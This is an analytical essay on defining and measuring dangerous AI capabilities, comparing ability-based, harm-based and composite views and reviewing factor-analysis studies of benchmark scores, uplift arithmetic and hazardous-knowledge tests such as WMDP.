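An opponent can answer that the key still has the disposition that really belongs to it, which is to open locks of a certain shape. That is true, but the key can still have lost the power to open that door. Park, another philosopher, argues against McKitrick's definition of an extrinsic disposition and all six of the examples offered for it, so what counts as one is still in dispute. The term matters little for dangerous capabilities, because "can open locks of this shape" and "can open this door" are different claims whatever we call them, and a change in the world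 can make the second false while the first stays true.

The same goes for a model that is good at finding a type of flaw that software companies have since repaired. It can still find such flaws in old code, but it can no longer use them to get its user into a computer with up-to-date software. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes such a model by what it can still do. The paper recommends rapid repairs to critical infrastructure so that attackers could not do severe harm "even with access to dangerous capabilities", which implies that the capabilities remain dangerous after the repairs. But the paper also uses threat modelling to decide which capabilities to test for, because the tests are meant as a proxy for the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind seems to use harm to choose the capability and then treat that capability as a property of the model.

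A harm-based definition needs to measure how many percentage points a model adds to an actor's chance of success, as well as the uplift ratio. In the four-step example, suppose one of the easy steps is buying synthetic DNA, and suppliers start screening orders so well that the chance of success at that step falls from 90% to 5%. The actor's overall chance is now about 0.4% without the model and 2% with it. The uplift ratio is still five, but the model now adds less than two percentage points, down from 29.

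Defences can also change which skills belong in a category. NIST counts getting around DNA screening among the capabilities to look for. If no supplier checked orders, this skill would be useless to an attacker and nobody would test for it. Once screening is common, the skill may be the bottleneck. A model that already had it would become more dangerous relative to other models when screening began, even though nobody had retrained it. Defenders of the ability-based view can accept that the skill existed beforehand, but they have more trouble explaining why it should join the category when screening begins, unless the category was defined by the harm from the start.

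### Testing against a fixed world

A developer must decide whether to release a model before anyone knows what defences it will meet. If the capability depends partly on those defences, a test in the developer's laboratory seems unable to detect it. NIST acknowledges that developers may also be unable to reproduce an attacker's time, resources or specialist knowledge, and that imitating an attack realistically could be dangerous or unethical.

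Evaluators can get round the problem by choosing a reference actor and a reference environment, then reporting what the model adds for that actor in that environment. Weight similarly depends on gravity, but bathroom scales are useful because everyone who uses them is on Earth. For biology, NIST offers three sample non-state actors: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone person or small group with little expertise. Evaluators can then specify how much time the actor has, what materials the actor can get, and how skilled the actor is at using AI. For cyber, they can group attackers by motive and sophistication and choose the defences the model has to get past. A developer can then test a specific claim before release, such as "Helps a lone novice finish this harmless stand-in procedure within eight weeks, using ordinary suppliers".

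Fixing the actor and the environment makes testing possible, but it weakens the harm-based view, because two identical models must then have the same capability, as they do under the ability-based view. Only the choice of actor and environment, and the duty to revise that choice, remain harm-based. NIST tells developers to update their estimates when changes in the wider world make people more or less vulnerable. Acting on a new estimate is easier for a company that runs a model on its own computers than for one that has published the model's weights, which it can't withdraw if a defence later fails.

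The choice of reference actor may also matter more than the model. A system that greatly helps a novice might not help a state laboratory at all. NIST notes that one capability can require several threat profiles, because a criminal organisation and a government might use automated flaw-finding differently. The capability then has a separate level for each actor rather than a single level to report. Developers may not be the right people to choose the actors, because much of what is known about real attackers is secret. NIST expects government bodies to provide some of the profiles for chemical and biological risks.

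### Inferring one skill from another

Fixing the reference does not settle whether a result on one task in the category is evidence about the others. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical structures, though people long thought it was one. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, asks us to imagine examining a vast number of pieces of jade, finding them all green, and then discovering that every piece was jadeite. We would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about the color of nephrite. Philosophers would say that "jade is green" is not projectible, because observing some members of the category would not support conclusions about the rest.

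Kim was writing about psychology. If pain is one physical state in humans and a very different one in another species, findings about human pain may not carry over to that species. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* explains that other philosophers had used this variety to argue that psychology cannot be reduced to physical science, and that Kim turned the argument against them. On Kim's view, such varied categories are "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, rejects this conclusion, which would overturn a widespread assumption in cognitive science and philosophy.

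This argument poses a problem for defining offensive cyber capability by harm. Suppose a developer gives a model a hundred flaw-finding puzzles, sees it fail most of them, and reports that its offensive cyber capability is low. Just as samples of jadeite are no guide to nephrite, the puzzle results are no guide to the model's ability at phishing, which could get an attacker into the same network. NIST similarly warns, on practical grounds, that performance on one task may not be reliable evidence about another, even when the two appear related. A harm-based definition makes the problem worse because it groups tasks without regard to whether they are alike.

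One reply is that dangerous-capability categories do not have to be scientific kinds. A list of things to save from a fire is useful even if examining the dog teaches you nothing about the stereo. A category defined by harm can be useful in the same way, as long as people treat it as a checklist and look at every important item. But Kim's argument still fully applies to a developer who defines the category by harm and then tests it as a single ability, using one convenient puzzle set to stand in for everything else.

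NIST points out that failure at one subtask can be strong evidence that a model will fail at the whole task. This holds even when the subtasks are unlike, because a model that cannot do one step of a chain cannot complete the chain by itself. The inference fails if there is another way around the step, or if the person using the model can do that step unaided. Success at one step also does not show that the model can manage the next.

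Harm-based categories are more reliable for inferences about damage and defences. Offline backups limit what a ransom gang can do whether it got in through a software flaw or a phishing email. Screening DNA orders can stop a dangerous purchase whichever model helped to plan it. For someone deciding which defences to pay for, "attacks that lock a hospital's files" is a projectible category, even though the skills behind such attacks do not form one.

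Kim's argument does not rule out that scores on unlike tasks are correlated. But giving two tasks the same name because they lead to the same harm is no reason to expect a correlation, so evaluators have to test both.

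## The view that the categories are composites

A developer that tests a model on phishing and on finding software flaws gets two scores, but usually has to make one decision about safeguards. On the composite view, the harm determines which abilities belong to a category, and a stated rule combines the levels of those abilities into one level for the category.

A driving licence works in much the same way. Governments test drivers because bad driving kills people, which is why the test covers eyesight, road rules and control of the car. These are different abilities, and people's eyesight would vary even if cars didn't exist. How the test combines them also matters, because someone with perfect eyesight who cannot brake should still fail.

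Supporters of this view agree with the harm-based position that a goal determines what belongs in each category, as it does for the category "things to save from a fire". They also accept Kim's point that evidence about one member of a mixed category may not carry over to another. But they think the members are real abilities, which evaluators can measure in a model before asking what anyone could do with them in the world.

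### Two ways to connect scores to a capability

Statisticians have two equations for the link between test scores and the thing the scores are about. In a reflective model, one underlying ability causes all the scores:

xᵢ = λᵢ·η + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the score on test i, and η (eta) is the ability, which nobody can observe directly. The loading λᵢ (lambda) is how much the score on test i rises when the ability rises by one unit. The term εᵢ (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a badly worded question.

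Suppose a developer has three tests of whether an AI model can find memory errors in code. If one ability causes all three scores, they should rise and fall together. If the ability and the scores are standardized and the tests' errors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on the ability, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56. The tests can also replace one another, so dropping one makes the estimate less reliable but doesn't change which ability is being estimated.

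In a formative model, the scores make up the category:

η = Σ γᵢ·xᵢ + ζ

The xᵢ are still test scores, but η is now the level of the category. Σ means "add up over all the tests", γᵢ (gamma) is the weight on test i, and ζ (zeta) covers anything that affects the level but the tests don't measure.

*Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which depends on education, income and occupational prestige. A pay rise improves a person's status, but a rise in status does not increase their education. The components need not correlate, and leaving one out changes what the total means, as when a measure of social interaction counts time with friends, strangers and coworkers but not family.

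The sociologist H. M. Blalock apparently first described the distinction in the 1960s. Bollen and Bauldry credit a 1991 paper by Bollen and Lennox with making it widely known. Before that, researchers commonly treated low correlations between test items as a sign of bad items, which is fair for a reflective model but wrong for a formative one.

Bollen and Bauldry recommend a thought experiment for telling reflective measures from formative ones. The researcher imagines a change in the thing of interest and asks whether every score would have to change, then imagines a change in what one score measures and asks whether the thing of interest would change. A model that gets better at finding memory errors should improve on all three tests, so those tests are reflective. A model that gets better only at phishing becomes more useful to an attacker, but a model could also become more useful without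 improving at phishing, so phishing is formative for offensive cyber.

Both equations can apply within the same category. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) discusses organisations with technological, managerial and learning capabilities. A reflective model may suit these capabilities if they are signs of one general capability, and a formative or composite model is easier to defend if they are resources that cannot substitute for each other. On the composite view, "offensive cyber" also has two levels, with several tests reflecting each ability and the abilities together forming the category.

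Statistics alone cannot show which structure is right. Kruasom points out that a reflective model can fit the data well for other reasons, such as a shared test format or one skill directly affecting another.

### Five steps with one weak link

Averaging, the obvious way to combine abilities, can be badly misleading. For example, an attack might have five necessary steps, at which an unaided actor has success chances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The mean is 0.76, but if the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is the product of these chances, about 0.13.

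Suppose the actor can now use one of two AI models. Model A raises the weak step from 0.2 to 0.6 and changes nothing else. Model B makes the four strong steps certain and leaves the weak one at 0.2. The mean across the five steps is 0.84 with either model, but the actor completes the attack about 39% of the time with Model A and 20% of the time with Model B.

Giving the weak step more weight helps only while that step stays weak. At the starting values, an extra percentage point at the weak step adds about 0.66 of a point to the overall chance, and an extra point at one of the strong steps adds about 0.15, so the weak step should have 4.5 times the weight of each strong step. But if a model raised the weak step to 0.9, all five steps should have equal weight, so no fixed set of weights is right for every model.

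Logarithms solve this problem. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so if pᵢ is the chance of success at step i and P is the chance of completing them all:

log P = Σ log pᵢ

This is the formative equation with each score set to log pᵢ, every weight set to 1 and ζ set to zero. In natural logarithms, Model A adds 1.10 to the total and Model B adds 0.42. If a step has no chance of success, its score is minus infinity, so no amount of skill at the other steps can make up for it.

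The right rule for combining scores depends on how the attack works. If phishing and flaw-finding are alternative ways into a network, with independent chances of 0.5 and 0.4, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7. A weak score on one route matters much less than it would in a chain, where every step must succeed.

### Dependence between steps

Multiplication is correct when each figure is the chance of success at a step *given that the earlier steps succeeded*. If an evaluator tested each step separately, from a fresh start, multiplying the results also requires independence, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another. This assumption could easily fail for real targets. A company that neglects its software updates may well neglect its monitoring too, so an attacker who gets past the first defence is likely to find the next one easier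 than average.

Model A is at least as dangerous as Model B, however the steps depend on one another. The overall chance of success is at most the chance at the weakest step, and at least one minus the sum of the chances of failure. For Model A, these chances of failure add up to 0.8, so the overall chance lies between 0.2 and 0.6. For Model B, only one step can fail, so the overall chance is exactly 0.2.

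The size of the danger is harder to estimate. Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimates for the phases of one type of cyberattack and got a 0.084 chance of completing it. Using evidence about the attack as a whole, they got 0.60 for an AI model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They call the sevenfold gap an open question and leave the 0.084 figure out of their estimates of harm. Their phase estimates were already conditional on the earlier phases, so dependence between phases should not explain the gap. Some of the phase estimates may have been too low for that model.

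Treating each step as either a success or a failure also loses information. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for each stage of an attack and calls it a strong assumption. In some of its scenarios, gathering information about the target arguably cannot fail, but the quality of that information affects the chances of success in later stages. Model B might similarly do the easy steps so well that the hard one became easier, which a table of five separate chances would not show.

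### When the actor can try again

The example so far allows one attempt at each step. Suppose the actor can make up to five independent attempts at the weak step and can tell when one has worked. An unaided actor's chance of succeeding at least once at that step then rises from 0.2 to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67.

| | Mean of the five chances | One attempt at every step | Up to five attempts at the weak step only | Up to five attempts at every step |
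|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Model A (helps with the weak step) | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model B (helps with the strong steps) | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Model B becomes slightly more dangerous than Model A when the actor can retry only the weak step, but it adds almost nothing when the actor can retry everything. Each model's abilities are the same in every column, but the number of attempts an actor gets depends on circumstances outside the model. For example, a failed break-in may alert the defenders, and a failed experiment may use up material that is hard to replace. A supporter of the composite view therefore has to take the combining rule, as well as the boundary, from a threat model.

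Retrying also depends on noticing failure. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper about AI systems that act in the physical world, gives a formula for the chance p* of truly succeeding at a step within k attempts:

p* = α·p·(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r)

Here p is the chance of success on each attempt, α (alpha) is how often the actor judges the result correctly, and r is the chance that an attempt leads to another try, because the actor either spots a failure or mistakes a success for one. With perfect judgement, five attempts at the weak step give a 0.67 chance of success, as before. If the actor judges correctly only 80% of the time, the chance falls to 0.43.

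AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, often lack the skill of noticing and repairing their own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes 2,518 recorded runs in which agents seldom noticed their mistakes and frequently could not recover from the first one. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a less than even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. The paper uses that calculation only as a baseline. In its own simple model, an agent's chance of getting through a long run depends mainly on how readily it recovers. Noticing and repairing mistakes could be useful in both a cyberattack and a laboratory, so this skill may be a shared component of categories that otherwise have little in common.

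Success rates on whole tasks are a poor guide to whether one step makes the next more likely to succeed, so evaluators who want to know this need results for each step. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that the researcher Ord first suggested that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human work, then concluded that their failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. The paper points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce a falling failure rate overall, even if the rate within each task stayed constant, because runs on the hard tasks tend to fail early and the remaining runs are mostly on easy tasks.

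### Whether a composite measures anything

Many measurement specialists would object to giving offensive cyber a single score. *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (Edwards, 2011) argues that researchers should abandon formative models. The paper is about management research, but its objections apply equally well here.

The first objection is that a total made from unlike parts is ambiguous. Edwards compares such a total to a single rating of an employee's task performance, dedication and dealings with colleagues. Nobody could tell which of the three a high rating reflected, just as nobody could tell Model A from Model B by their shared mean of 0.84. Publishing the weights does not fully solve this. If AI models score between 88 and 92 on phishing but between 10 and 80 on avoiding detection, differences in the total will mostly reflect differences in avoiding detection, even with equal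 weights.

Edwards also objects that the data cannot determine the weights, because nobody observes η. Researchers have to add at least two measures of η or of its effects, and the weights then depend on which measures they choose. Weights that best predict success at stealing data could differ from those that best predict success at locking files for ransom, though both totals would be called "offensive cyber". The standard formative equation also has no term for errors in the individual scores, so using it means assuming that every test is perfectly accurate. Finally, Edwards argues that a part cannot cause the whole it belongs to, so if the category is nothing more than its ingredients, it makes little sense to say that they produce it.

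Bollen and Bauldry reply that "formative" covers two kinds of indicator. Causal indicators affect something that exists apart from them, and ζ stands for its other causes. Their weights should stay roughly the same whichever outcome a researcher uses. Bollen (2007) argues in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator* that if they do not, the researcher has specified the model wrongly. Composite indicators are just the ingredients of a weighted sum, with no ζ, and researchers can choose their weights for convenience and change them with the purpose.

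Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, examined seven common criticisms, including most of those above. They concluded that critics often confuse the two kinds of indicator, or treat problems common to all measurement as specific to causal-formative indicators. They subtitled the paper "A Minority Report", and theirs does appear to be the minority view. *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* says that most authors have rejected formative measurement, and names Bollen and Diamantopoulos as exceptions.

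For dangerous capabilities, the distinction answers the objection about parts and wholes. A particular actor's chance of completing a particular attack is a fact about the world whether or not anyone has tested a model, and skills can raise it. A company's overall "cyber score", by contrast, exists only through the company's rule for calculating it. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* calls this "measurement by fiat" and compares it to professional accreditation. Accreditation can be very useful, but the score has no meaning beyond the rule, so the rule must be public and justified. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, recommends an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state what a higher score means and which skills they think the tasks involve.

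The objection about ambiguity is harder to answer, but it counts against the total rather than the abilities. Edwards proposes measuring each ingredient with several reflective tests and treating the whole as influenced by the ingredients rather than by the raw scores. Where the whole is only a combination, Edwards would drop it and relate each ingredient directly to the outcome, since the name is then "nothing more than a label". Supporters of the composite view would lose little by accepting this. They would give up the single score, but evaluators could still use the category "offensive cyber" to know which abilities to look for and why.

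### Categories that become real clusters

A category could begin as a label for a list and later turn out to describe something more unified. The philosopher Richard Boyd's theory of homeostatic property clusters allows for this. A cluster is a set of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism. Biological species are the standard example. Their members share features because of common ancestry and reproduction, even though individuals vary and the boundaries between species are blurred.

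*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) applies the theory to general intelligence in AI, but the argument also applies to dangerous capabilities. Establishing that a model's abilities form a cluster takes more than listing the ones it happens to have at one moment. It also requires showing what holds them together and whether they stay together under stress.

Training could turn a category first defined by harm into a real division among an AI model's abilities. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of practice break-ins and rewards it only when the whole attack succeeds. The model would be under pressure to improve at every skill the attack required, including skills that were previously unrelated. The link between these skills might be fragile, since another developer could separate them again by training only on finding flaws.

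Psychiatry may have a precedent. The criteria for substance use disorder in DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, cover very different kinds of problem, including withdrawal symptoms and interference with important activities. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* reports that the criteria nonetheless behave as if they measured one dimension. Evidently, the items on a mixed list drawn up for practical reasons can still tend to occur together.

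For AI, the common cause might be too broad to unify any particular category. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that the "capabilities" statisticians extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. Greater size could improve all the cyber skills together, but it would also improve unrelated skills such as writing poetry. The cyber skills would therefore form a real cluster only if they rose together more than general capability predicts.

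As Reynolds notes, skills can also cluster across a population without depending on one another within any individual. AI models might be good at both phishing and flaw-finding merely because their developers trained them on similar data. To test a single system more directly, Reynolds suggests degrading one ability and seeing whether others get worse. If damaging a model's flaw-finding also damaged its ability to avoid detection, but not its ordinary programming, that would be much stronger evidence of a cluster than a correlation between scores.

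Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) dispute the cluster account of scientific categories, arguing that Boyd's theory leaves out many kinds that successful sciences use and includes some that science rejects. Evaluators can leave this dispute open. They need to know whether a result on one test will still be a good guide to the result on another after the next round of training, and a cluster with a known mechanism gives them some reason to expect that it will.

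### What each position predicts

The positions lead to different predictions about tests, defences and attempts to remove abilities from models. The table below has two columns for the ability-based position, for its domain-skill and general-capability versions. The harm-based and composite positions largely agree about correlations, so scores alone will rarely show which is right. They differ more about what changes when defences improve. On the composite view, an evaluator can then keep the measured abilities and revise only the rule for combining them.

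| Question | One skill per category | One general capability | Defined by harm | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do scores in a category correlate beyond general capability? | Yes | No, or hardly at all | There is no reason to expect it | Yes for tests of the same ability; between abilities, only if they form a cluster |
| Does the level change when only the world changes? | No | No | Yes | The abilities stay the same, but the category's level can change with the combining rule |
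| Can a developer remove the category alone? | Yes, if the skill is separable from its neighbours | No, because useful abilities would suffer too | Not as a unit, though better defences can lower its level without altering the model | Only ability by ability, though removing one bottleneck may be enough |
| Does one test predict another? | Yes, within the category | Yes, across categories as well | Not because they share a category | Yes for tests of the same ability; between abilities, only if they form a cluster |

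## Do test scores show separate dangerous abilities?

The two versions of the ability-based view differ on whether test scores within a category correlate more than general capability would explain. Researchers have looked for such correlations in the scores of many models, but mostly on ordinary benchmarks rather than tests of dangerous abilities.

### One large factor

Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in AI. Across 591 models and twelve tests, the average correlation between two tests was 0.73, so one test typically accounted for about half of the variation in another (0.73² ≈ 0.53). The general factor, which is what the test scores have in common, correlated at about 0.6 with a model's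 number of parameters, the values set during training. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

To find factors, statisticians start with the correlations between every pair of tests. They look for the weighted combination of tests that accounts for the most variation between models, then for a second combination that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. Each combination has an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variation it accounts for, in units where each test contributes 1. With twelve tests, every eigenvalue would be 1 if the tests were uncorrelated, while if they all correlated perfectly, the first would be 12 and the rest 0. Factor analysis proper also sets aside the variation unique to each test, so that one badly worded test does not produce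 a separate factor.

It is hard to decide how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps any factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because a factor that explains less variance than a single test summarizes little. Parallel analysis is often stricter. The researcher generates random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than random scores usually produce.

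Studies of language models have kept very different numbers of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) kept three. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) kept eight. Ryan Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, kept five, and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) kept one.

| Study | Models | Tests | Stopping rule | Factors kept |
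|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule, plus a target of 85% of the variation | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

The number of factors is therefore a poor guide to the number of abilities. Even parallel analysis gave three different counts. Using more tests allows more factors to appear, and a small factor is easier to distinguish from chance in a sample of thousands. Maimon and colleagues say they are not claiming that eight is the one correct number.

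A test's name does not reliably show which factor it belongs to either. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tests, but in that study GPQA fell under the graduate-level reasoning factor and TriviaQA under the long-document understanding factor. A set of benchmarks also cannot produce a hacking factor if none of them tests hacking.

### Adjusting for size

Among schoolchildren, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Kearns suspected that benchmark scores similarly rise together because they increase with model size. The thesis used 19 short tests from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, ranging from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared, and it rose with the number of parameters.

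To adjust for size, Kearns fitted a curve that predicted each test score from a model's number of parameters, then subtracted the predicted score from the actual one. For example, if the curve predicts 60% on sarcasm for a model with seven billion parameters and the model scores 70%, the difference is ten points. If models that score above the prediction on sarcasm also tend to do so on logic puzzles, the effect of size, as estimated by the curve, cannot explain the pattern.

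After adjusting for the number of parameters, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so model size explains only part of the agreement. Some of the remaining correlation may come from other differences in what went into the models, such as training data, which can vary greatly between models of the same size.

Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory, a proxy for model size. The main evidence comes from a statistical model that both included each AI model's parameter count and used an S-shaped curve to relate capability to scores, because scores flatten out near zero skill and near full marks. In this analysis, the dominant factor split into three sizeable ones, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the choice of curve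 seems to explain most of the change. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation had the opposite effect, raising the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. The dominance of the general factor therefore depends partly on how the analyst converts scores into capabilities.

Kearns also tested how well the estimated capabilities predict scores. For each of the 19 tests, Kearns estimated every AI model's capabilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining test to learn how those capabilities related to it, and then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 using only model size (the number of parameters), 1.47 using an existing method that summarises scores without allowing for measurement error, and 1.16 using Kearns's method. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single test. The much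 larger error from size alone is more informative, because it suggests that scores on other tests contain a lot of information that model size does not.

### Two tests that disagree

Zhu asked whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and multi-step tasks with software tools, measure anything that a general score misses. The same question could also be asked about cyber benchmarks, because people group both kinds by purpose.

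Zhu's data came from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main results are based on those. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before the analysis and reported any hypothesis that missed its mark as a failure.

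The structural test was whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. Companies now rarely publish parameter counts for their leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. In an analysis with three factors, the adjustment lowered the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. That drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of 33. After the adjustment, parallel analysis still kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks failed the test. They loaded together on one factor when Zhu forced the analysis to extract three, but none of the stopping rules supported extracting that many.

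In the predictive test, Zhu examined whether several factors predict economic scores better than one number does. Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn, predicted its scores from the other eleven, and checked the predictions on configurations not used to fit them. The plain average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in economic scores. Three factors accounted for 81%, an improvement larger than chance would easily explain, so by this test the average leaves out some information that helps predict economic scores.

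These two results are compatible because the structural test is much harder to pass than the predictive one. Suppose the four economic benchmarks correlated perfectly with one another, while every other pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.79, the average in Zhu's data. The economic benchmarks would then clearly share something that the other eight lacked, but the second eigenvalue would be only 0.62. Kaiser's rule requires 1, and parallel analysis with 96 configurations requires about 1.57. When a general factor is this strong, a real but modest second ability is unlikely to pass the structural test. A predictive test can detect it because even a small improvement in prediction counts if it is consistent.

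The predictive result is still weak support for a separate economic ability. The extra factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. The test therefore shows that the twelve benchmarks measure more than one thing, but not that economic skill is one of those things. The extra factors improved predictions with linear methods, which fitted best, but made them worse with methods based on decision trees. And whenever Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained available to predict it. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four together would be a stronger test.

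### Tests that share a name

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped four on which the best models barely beat average ones and four on which rankings depended on whether a model followed the answer format. They sorted the benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure, into four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, such as refusal and bias. They then checked these groups for convergent and discriminant validity.

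Capability tests mostly lacked discriminant validity. Scores on reasoning tests correlated with one another, but often correlated just as strongly with scores on knowledge tests. The team also checked this using individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they estimated each model's ability either once for both or separately for each, and compared how well the two versions predicted held-out answers. Estimating separate abilities improved AUROC, the ranking measure that Zhou and colleagues used, by 0.016 for two reasoning tests and by 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test. So there was no more reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities than to treat two reasoning tests as measuring different ones.

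For several safety concepts, such as refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, model rankings on different tests of the same concept often had correlations near or below zero. This is weak evidence that dangerous capabilities are also mixtures of unrelated abilities, because most of these tests measure how a model behaves rather than what it can do. A model's willingness to answer a rude question, for example, has little bearing on whether it can find flaws in software. Some of the safety concepts may also be composites, like the Apgar score for newborn babies, which Desai and colleagues mention and which combines five signs that need not correlate.

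Sharing a test format predicted how strongly two benchmarks would correlate better than sharing a concept did. When the team used both as predictors, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they classified format only by whether another AI model marks the benchmark, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell slightly below zero. A study of dangerous capabilities that tested biology with multiple-choice questions and cyber with practice break-ins could therefore find two distinct factors just because the formats differed.

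The study did not remove the general factor. Scores on reasoning and knowledge tests may therefore agree because stronger models do better on both, which could hide a real difference between the two abilities. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the main component from every benchmark and repeating the comparison, which would bring their approach closer to Zhu's.

### Hazardous knowledge

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) worried that companies could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, they measured how closely safety benchmarks, including tests of hazardous knowledge, track general capability. They combined twelve ordinary benchmarks into a capability score for each model, using the weighted sum on which models differed most. They then correlated models' rankings on that score with their rankings on each safety benchmark, mostly using 26 chat models.

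One of the benchmarks was WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. Its correlations with general capability were −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cyber. These are negative because Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer, which for WMDP meant that more correct answers gave a lower score. The correlation between general capability and correct answers was therefore strongly positive in all three subjects.

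For comparison, the capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the ordinary benchmarks, so a typical one would correlate with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. That correlation is slightly inflated because the score was built from them. Even so, the three parts of WMDP look much like three more ordinary benchmarks. Ren and colleagues warn of the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two things differ because their names do. They were writing about safety research, but the warning applies at least as well to "biosecurity knowledge" and "cybersecurity knowledge".

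That is good evidence for the general-capability view of hazardous *knowledge*, at least in models from 2024 and earlier. It does not show that nothing else is there. A correlation of 0.86 leaves about a quarter of the variation in cyber rankings unexplained, and the leftovers might or might not follow a pattern. If biology and cyber had only general capability in common, the correlation between them should be about 0.875 × 0.860 = 0.75. The standard formula for the correlation that remains after removing general capability is:

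r(b,c | g) = (r(b,c) − r(b,g)·r(c,g)) / √[(1 − r(b,g)²)(1 − r(c,g)²)]

Here b is the biology score, c is the cyber score and g is general capability. If biology and cyber scores correlated at 0.75, the adjusted correlation would be almost zero. If they correlated at 0.85, it would be about 0.39, which would suggest that the scores shared something besides general capability, such as a multiple-choice format or similar training data. Before the adjustment, both 0.75 and 0.85 would look like strong agreement.

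The same calculation would test the domain-skill view within a category. A clearly positive result for two cyber tests would be some evidence for that view, as long as the tests had different formats and the result was higher than for a cyber test paired with a biology test.

A further problem with more recent scores is that they can reflect refusals as well as knowledge. Desai and colleagues used WMDP as their only test of hazardous knowledge, grouped it under "unsafe behavior" with tests of sycophancy and attitudes associated with advanced AI risks, and marked refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions they asked, so it could not have scored above 33.4%, even if it answered all the others correctly. Guessing among four options would give 25%. On Harding and Sharadin's account, refusals do not count as failures, so that score is very weak evidence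 of what the model knows. If newer models know more and refuse more, the link between hazardous-knowledge scores and general capability could weaken or even reverse while their hazardous knowledge kept growing.

None of these studies ran Zhu's pair of tests on dangerous-capability benchmarks. That would require several benchmarks per category, in more than one format, and scores from many models, with refusals handled separately. The analyst would adjust for release date and look for a cyber factor, then hide all the cyber scores at once and see how well the remaining scores predicted them. If a general score predicted them almost perfectly, a separate cyber skill would explain little more. If it did not, the analyst would still have to check whether the prediction errors on different cyber benchmarks were correlated. These studies don't refute the idea of one skill per category, because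 they didn't test it.

### Correlations among related models

Reynolds's point about populations applies to all these studies. A shared factor would not prove that any one model uses the same internal mechanisms for two tasks. Kearns says the thesis cannot support causal claims and, much like Reynolds, suggests intervening on the circuits inside a model instead.

Related models also make samples look larger than they are. The leaderboard that Kearns used had 4,576 models but only 64 architectures. When Zhu counted each model once rather than once per reasoning setting, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%, so how models are counted can change the result considerably. Desai and colleagues accounted for similarities between related models by resampling whole model families when they estimated their uncertainty about rankings.

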